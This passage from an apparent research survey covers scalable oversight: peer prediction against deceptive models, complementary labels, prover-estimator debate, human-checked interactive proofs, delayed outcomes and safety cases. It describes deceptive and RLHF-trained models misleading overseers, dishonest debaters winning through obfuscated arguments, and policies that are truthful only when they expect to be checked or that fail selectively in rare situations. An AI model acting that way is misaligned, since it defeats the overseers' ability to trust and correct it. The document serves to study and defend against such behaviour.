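The pattern isn't smooth across predictors. In the test with honest and deceptive versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the honest version scored higher on 78.5% of questions with a 360-million-parameter predictor, 44.3% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen predictor, and 74.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The pattern also appeared with the question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had trained through RLHF, so it isn't limited to models prompted to lie.

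The evidence that peer prediction can separate right answers from wrong ones is weaker than the evidence that it can separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Across the answers of four models, peer-prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the predictor had 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 at 3 billion and −0.16 at 7 billion. The scores of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.24. If the negative correlation also holds among answers to the same question, training a policy on those peer-prediction scores would make it worse.

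Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no label tend to be low, and that average scores and average accuracy correlate more strongly across subjects, at 0.50. That doesn't explain the negative values, and comparing subjects has the pooling problem described earlier. The relationship also ranged from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

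The equilibrium can also break down when many models deceive. With four answering models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deception earned higher scores once two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, honesty still mostly scored higher, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for models with different expectations, which requires large and varied groups of answering models and predictors. Suppose one answer can change the probability of another by a factor of at most 2.7, and different models' estimates differ by at most the same factor. With four possible answers, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that no model gains more than 0.1 by lying takes about 1,470 answering models and as many predictors. Even this guarantee would be loose, because an honest answer scored only 0.07 in the example above. Smaller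 groups may do well in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

A tester can calibrate the method by running it on similar questions with known answers and calculating $J$ or the correlation within each question. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the predictor this way. This again assumes that results on checkable questions carry over to questions that can't be checked.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

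Specialists who can only rule answers out, like the cardiologist described earlier, give the tester complementary labels, each of which names one wrong option. If questions have $K$ options and the policy's answer differs from the excluded option on a share $q$ of them, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* estimates the policy's accuracy as

$$\hat A = (K-1)\,q-(K-2)$$

In the earlier example, a model picked the excluded option on 10% of four-option questions, so $q$ is 0.90 and the estimate is 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 70%.

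The formula assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be the excluded one. If specialists chose which option to exclude, they would probably choose obviously wrong ones. The policy would rarely pick those, so the estimate would be too high. The tester can avoid this by assigning one specialist to each option, choosing a specialist at random for each question, and asking only whether the answer belongs to that specialist's field. If the specialist says no, the tester gets a complementary label, and if yes, an ordinary one.

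Complementary labels carry less information than ordinary ones. To reach the same precision, the tester needs $1+(K-2)/A$ times as many, where $K$ is the number of options and $A$ is the policy's accuracy. That is about 4 times as many with four options and an accuracy of 70%, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. In a test where the policy had to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, ordinary labels gave an estimated accuracy of 19%, with an average standard deviation of 7 points. Complementary labels gave 11% with a standard deviation of 16 points, although there were 15 times as many of them.

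The paper estimates a policy's accuracy, but the same labels can also score an overseer. The tester applies the formula separately to the answers the overseer approves and those it rejects. Suppose an overseer approves 600 of 1,000 answers to four-option questions. The policy's answer matches the excluded option in 5% of the approved cases and 25% of the rejected ones, so about 85% of the approved answers and 25% of the rejected answers are right. The overseer has then approved 510 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and rejected 100 right answers and 300 wrong ones. The true positive rate is 510/610, or 0.84, the false positive rate is 90/390, or 0.23, and $J$ is about 0.61. Splitting the answers makes each estimate noisier, so the tester needs more labels.

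Using the exclusions directly as a reward is riskier. If every answer except the excluded option earns a reward, the right answer to a four-option question always earns it, but so do two of the three wrong options. The average $J$ is 1/3, which is enough for training to help if the excluded option changes from one training pass to the next. If it stays the same, the same two wrong options are rewarded every time, and the policy can converge on one of them.

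The estimates also depend on specialists being right when they rule out an answer. In the example with 70% accuracy, the estimate falls to 61% if specialists exclude the correct answer in 5% of cases. The experiments didn't test this, because the researchers generated the specialists' verdicts from known answers.

### What the debate theorems guarantee

An alternative to estimating a signal's error rate is to try to design an oversight method that provably rewards the truth. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2018 proof by Irving and colleagues that a judge with little computing power can decide very complex questions by watching two powerful debaters. The debaters repeatedly break a claim into smaller ones and pursue the part they disagree about, so the judge has to check only the last and simplest claim.

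For example, a model writes a large code change, and its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge now has to check only the version number. If each round halves the disputed steps, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one.

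The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the false step. Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can win by splitting an easy question into parts that nobody can check, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the debaters are asked whether a large number is prime, and it is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime. But the dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. To show which claim is false, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and this is so hard that common encryption relies on the difficulty. The honest debater knows that the argument has a flaw but can't point to it, and loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also arose without prompting in earlier debate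 experiments by Barnes (2020).

One remedy, published in 2024, requires the debaters to write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater then needs only a realistic amount of computing power, but the debate loses the advantage of examining just a small part of a long argument.

#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep this advantage by giving the opponent an easier job. The opponent, now the estimator, only has to assign each claim a probability of being true, rather than find the flaw.

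1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability for the answer.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. The prover earns a reward if these show an error in the direction it stated, and loses if the error is in the other direction.
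4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. At the last level, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

In the prime number example, suppose the prover names ten ranges and exactly one contains a factor. The estimator can rate the overall claim as false and give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know which range contains the factor either, so it will probably pick one that doesn't, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it splits that range into ten, the error at the next level is about 0.01. So the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

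However, the estimator can also make a sound argument fail by giving low probabilities to many subclaims. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a $\rho$ of 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has a $\rho$ of 10. If a true answer has no stable argument, the method tends to reject that answer.

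For an argument with $d$ levels, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average. A prover that answers a fraction $a$ of questions correctly earns at most $a/\rho^{d+1}+\eta$, where $\eta$ shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. The prover therefore answers almost all questions correctly at equilibrium.

With a $\rho$ of 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees the honest prover a reward of only 1/4,096. To guarantee that more than 95% of answers are right, it then requires stable arguments with answerable subclaims for all but about two questions in a million. These conditions are sufficient, so training may succeed without them, but a developer couldn't then cite the theorem as the reason.

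In principle, the prover's average reward could be a check that needs no labels, because a high enough average implies a high share of right answers. This works only if the estimator is as strong as the theorem requires. A small average is also hard to measure. If rewards had a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring an average of 1/4,096 to within 10% would take about 64 million debates.

The theorem also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and that the human judgments at the last level are correct. The debate experiments described earlier used simpler forms of debate, so they don't test the theorem. Three of the paper's authors found that the original definition of stability made the main theorem false, and a July 2026 revision replaced that definition.

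### Random checks with a known error rate

People make mistakes even on simple checks, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build this into their guarantee. In their method, a person repeatedly checks small parts of a model's claim and rejects the whole claim as soon as one check fails. The task has to supply an upper bound $q$ on the chance that a false claim passes a check, whatever the model says. If the person carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least $c$, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

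$$\bar q = 1-c\,(1-q)$$

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by $1/\bar q$, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches $1/\delta$. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most $\delta$. A true claim has to pass every check, so its probability of acceptance is at least the product, over all the checks, of the probability that the model responds adequately and the probability that the person checks correctly.

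The method works well when one check has a good chance of exposing an error. To test whether a matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, a person can pick a random list of zeros and ones, $r$, and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This exposes a wrong product at least half of the time and takes much less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices. With assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full multiplication by hand:

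| Method | Chance of accepting a wrong product | Chance of accepting a right product |
|---|---|---|
| Five random checks | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |
| One full multiplication | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |

Both guarantee a $J$ of about 0.88, so they would be about equally good for training. The random checks are better at rejecting wrong products, which matters more when someone relies on each accepted answer.

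Other tasks are much less suitable. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks only one, a random check finds the problem 1% of the time. Reaching a $\delta$ of 5% takes 299 checks even if the organizer never makes a mistake, so checking all 100 requirements once would be easier. The model also has to answer every check adequately. If it does so 99% of the time, a correct schedule is guaranteed only about a 5% chance of being accepted after 299 checks.

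Unlike a measured $J$, the bounds, where they hold, apply to each claim separately and to any strategy, so the limit on false approvals stays valid as the policy changes. But the assumed rate of human error also has to hold when the model is trying to confuse the person. That is hard to guarantee, because human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments made more mistakes after the model was trained with RLHF. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used a language model as the checker, so they provide no estimate of human error. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest only for some combinations of task and model pair.

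### Outcomes as a delayed check

Later outcomes can also serve as the missing reference labels if the tester saves each verdict with a date and a copy of the policy. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use outcomes to control an AI agent directly. Their method makes the agent more cautious after each observed loss and less cautious after each safe action, which holds the long-run rate of losses to a chosen target.

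A long delay limits how useful outcomes are for training. If outcomes take six months to arrive and a developer trains a new policy every month, the latest $J$ describes a policy about six versions old. It can reveal that an overseer has been approving bad work for months, but it arrives too late to stop a training run that goes wrong this week. It also can't prevent mistakes that must not happen even once, since the label arrives only after the damage.

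### From a measured signal to a safety case

A developer who trains on a signal has to decide whether the resulting model is safe to use. A safety case is an argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. It divides a main claim about the system into subclaims, then explains why the subclaims are enough and how the developer has dealt with objections. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies this format to a model trained through debate. It concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on the argument.

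Any argument from a training signal to safe use needs at least four claims, and measurements support some of them better than others.

| Claim | What measurement can contribute |
|---|---|
| The signal rewarded truth during training | $J$ or the agent score difference on the policy's own outputs, if labels exist |
| Training made the policy truthful | Accuracy on new tasks, compared with a run on shuffled verdicts |
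| The policy stays truthful in use | Repeated checks and delayed outcomes, which say little about rare situations |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | How often errors occur, but not how much each one costs |

The methods in this section mainly help with the first claim when labels are missing. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a policy can earn high reward from a good signal while being truthful only when its inputs suggest that someone is checking. The third requires evidence from after deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on safety cases for AI alignment for mostly using them to justify a finished system, whereas developers in other safety-critical industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. Developers should therefore plan the post-deployment checks in advance, including what result would lead them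 to withdraw the model.

The fourth claim depends more on the setting than on the signal. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of its outputs. If researchers use it to answer 10,000 questions and check the important answers, they have to deal with about ten mistakes. If the model takes 10,000 actions and any mistake could cause irreversible harm, the chance that it makes no mistakes is about 0.005%. To keep the chance of any mistake below 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in a million. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3 million labelled actions with no errors.

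The average also doesn't show where the mistakes occur. A policy with an error rate of 0.1% could fail every time in the one situation out of a thousand where failure does the most harm. A random sample of its outputs would contain few such situations, and a policy that could recognise them might behave well everywhere else. A signal that favours good outputs on average is enough for training, but giving a model control over irreversible actions requires evidence about those situations.
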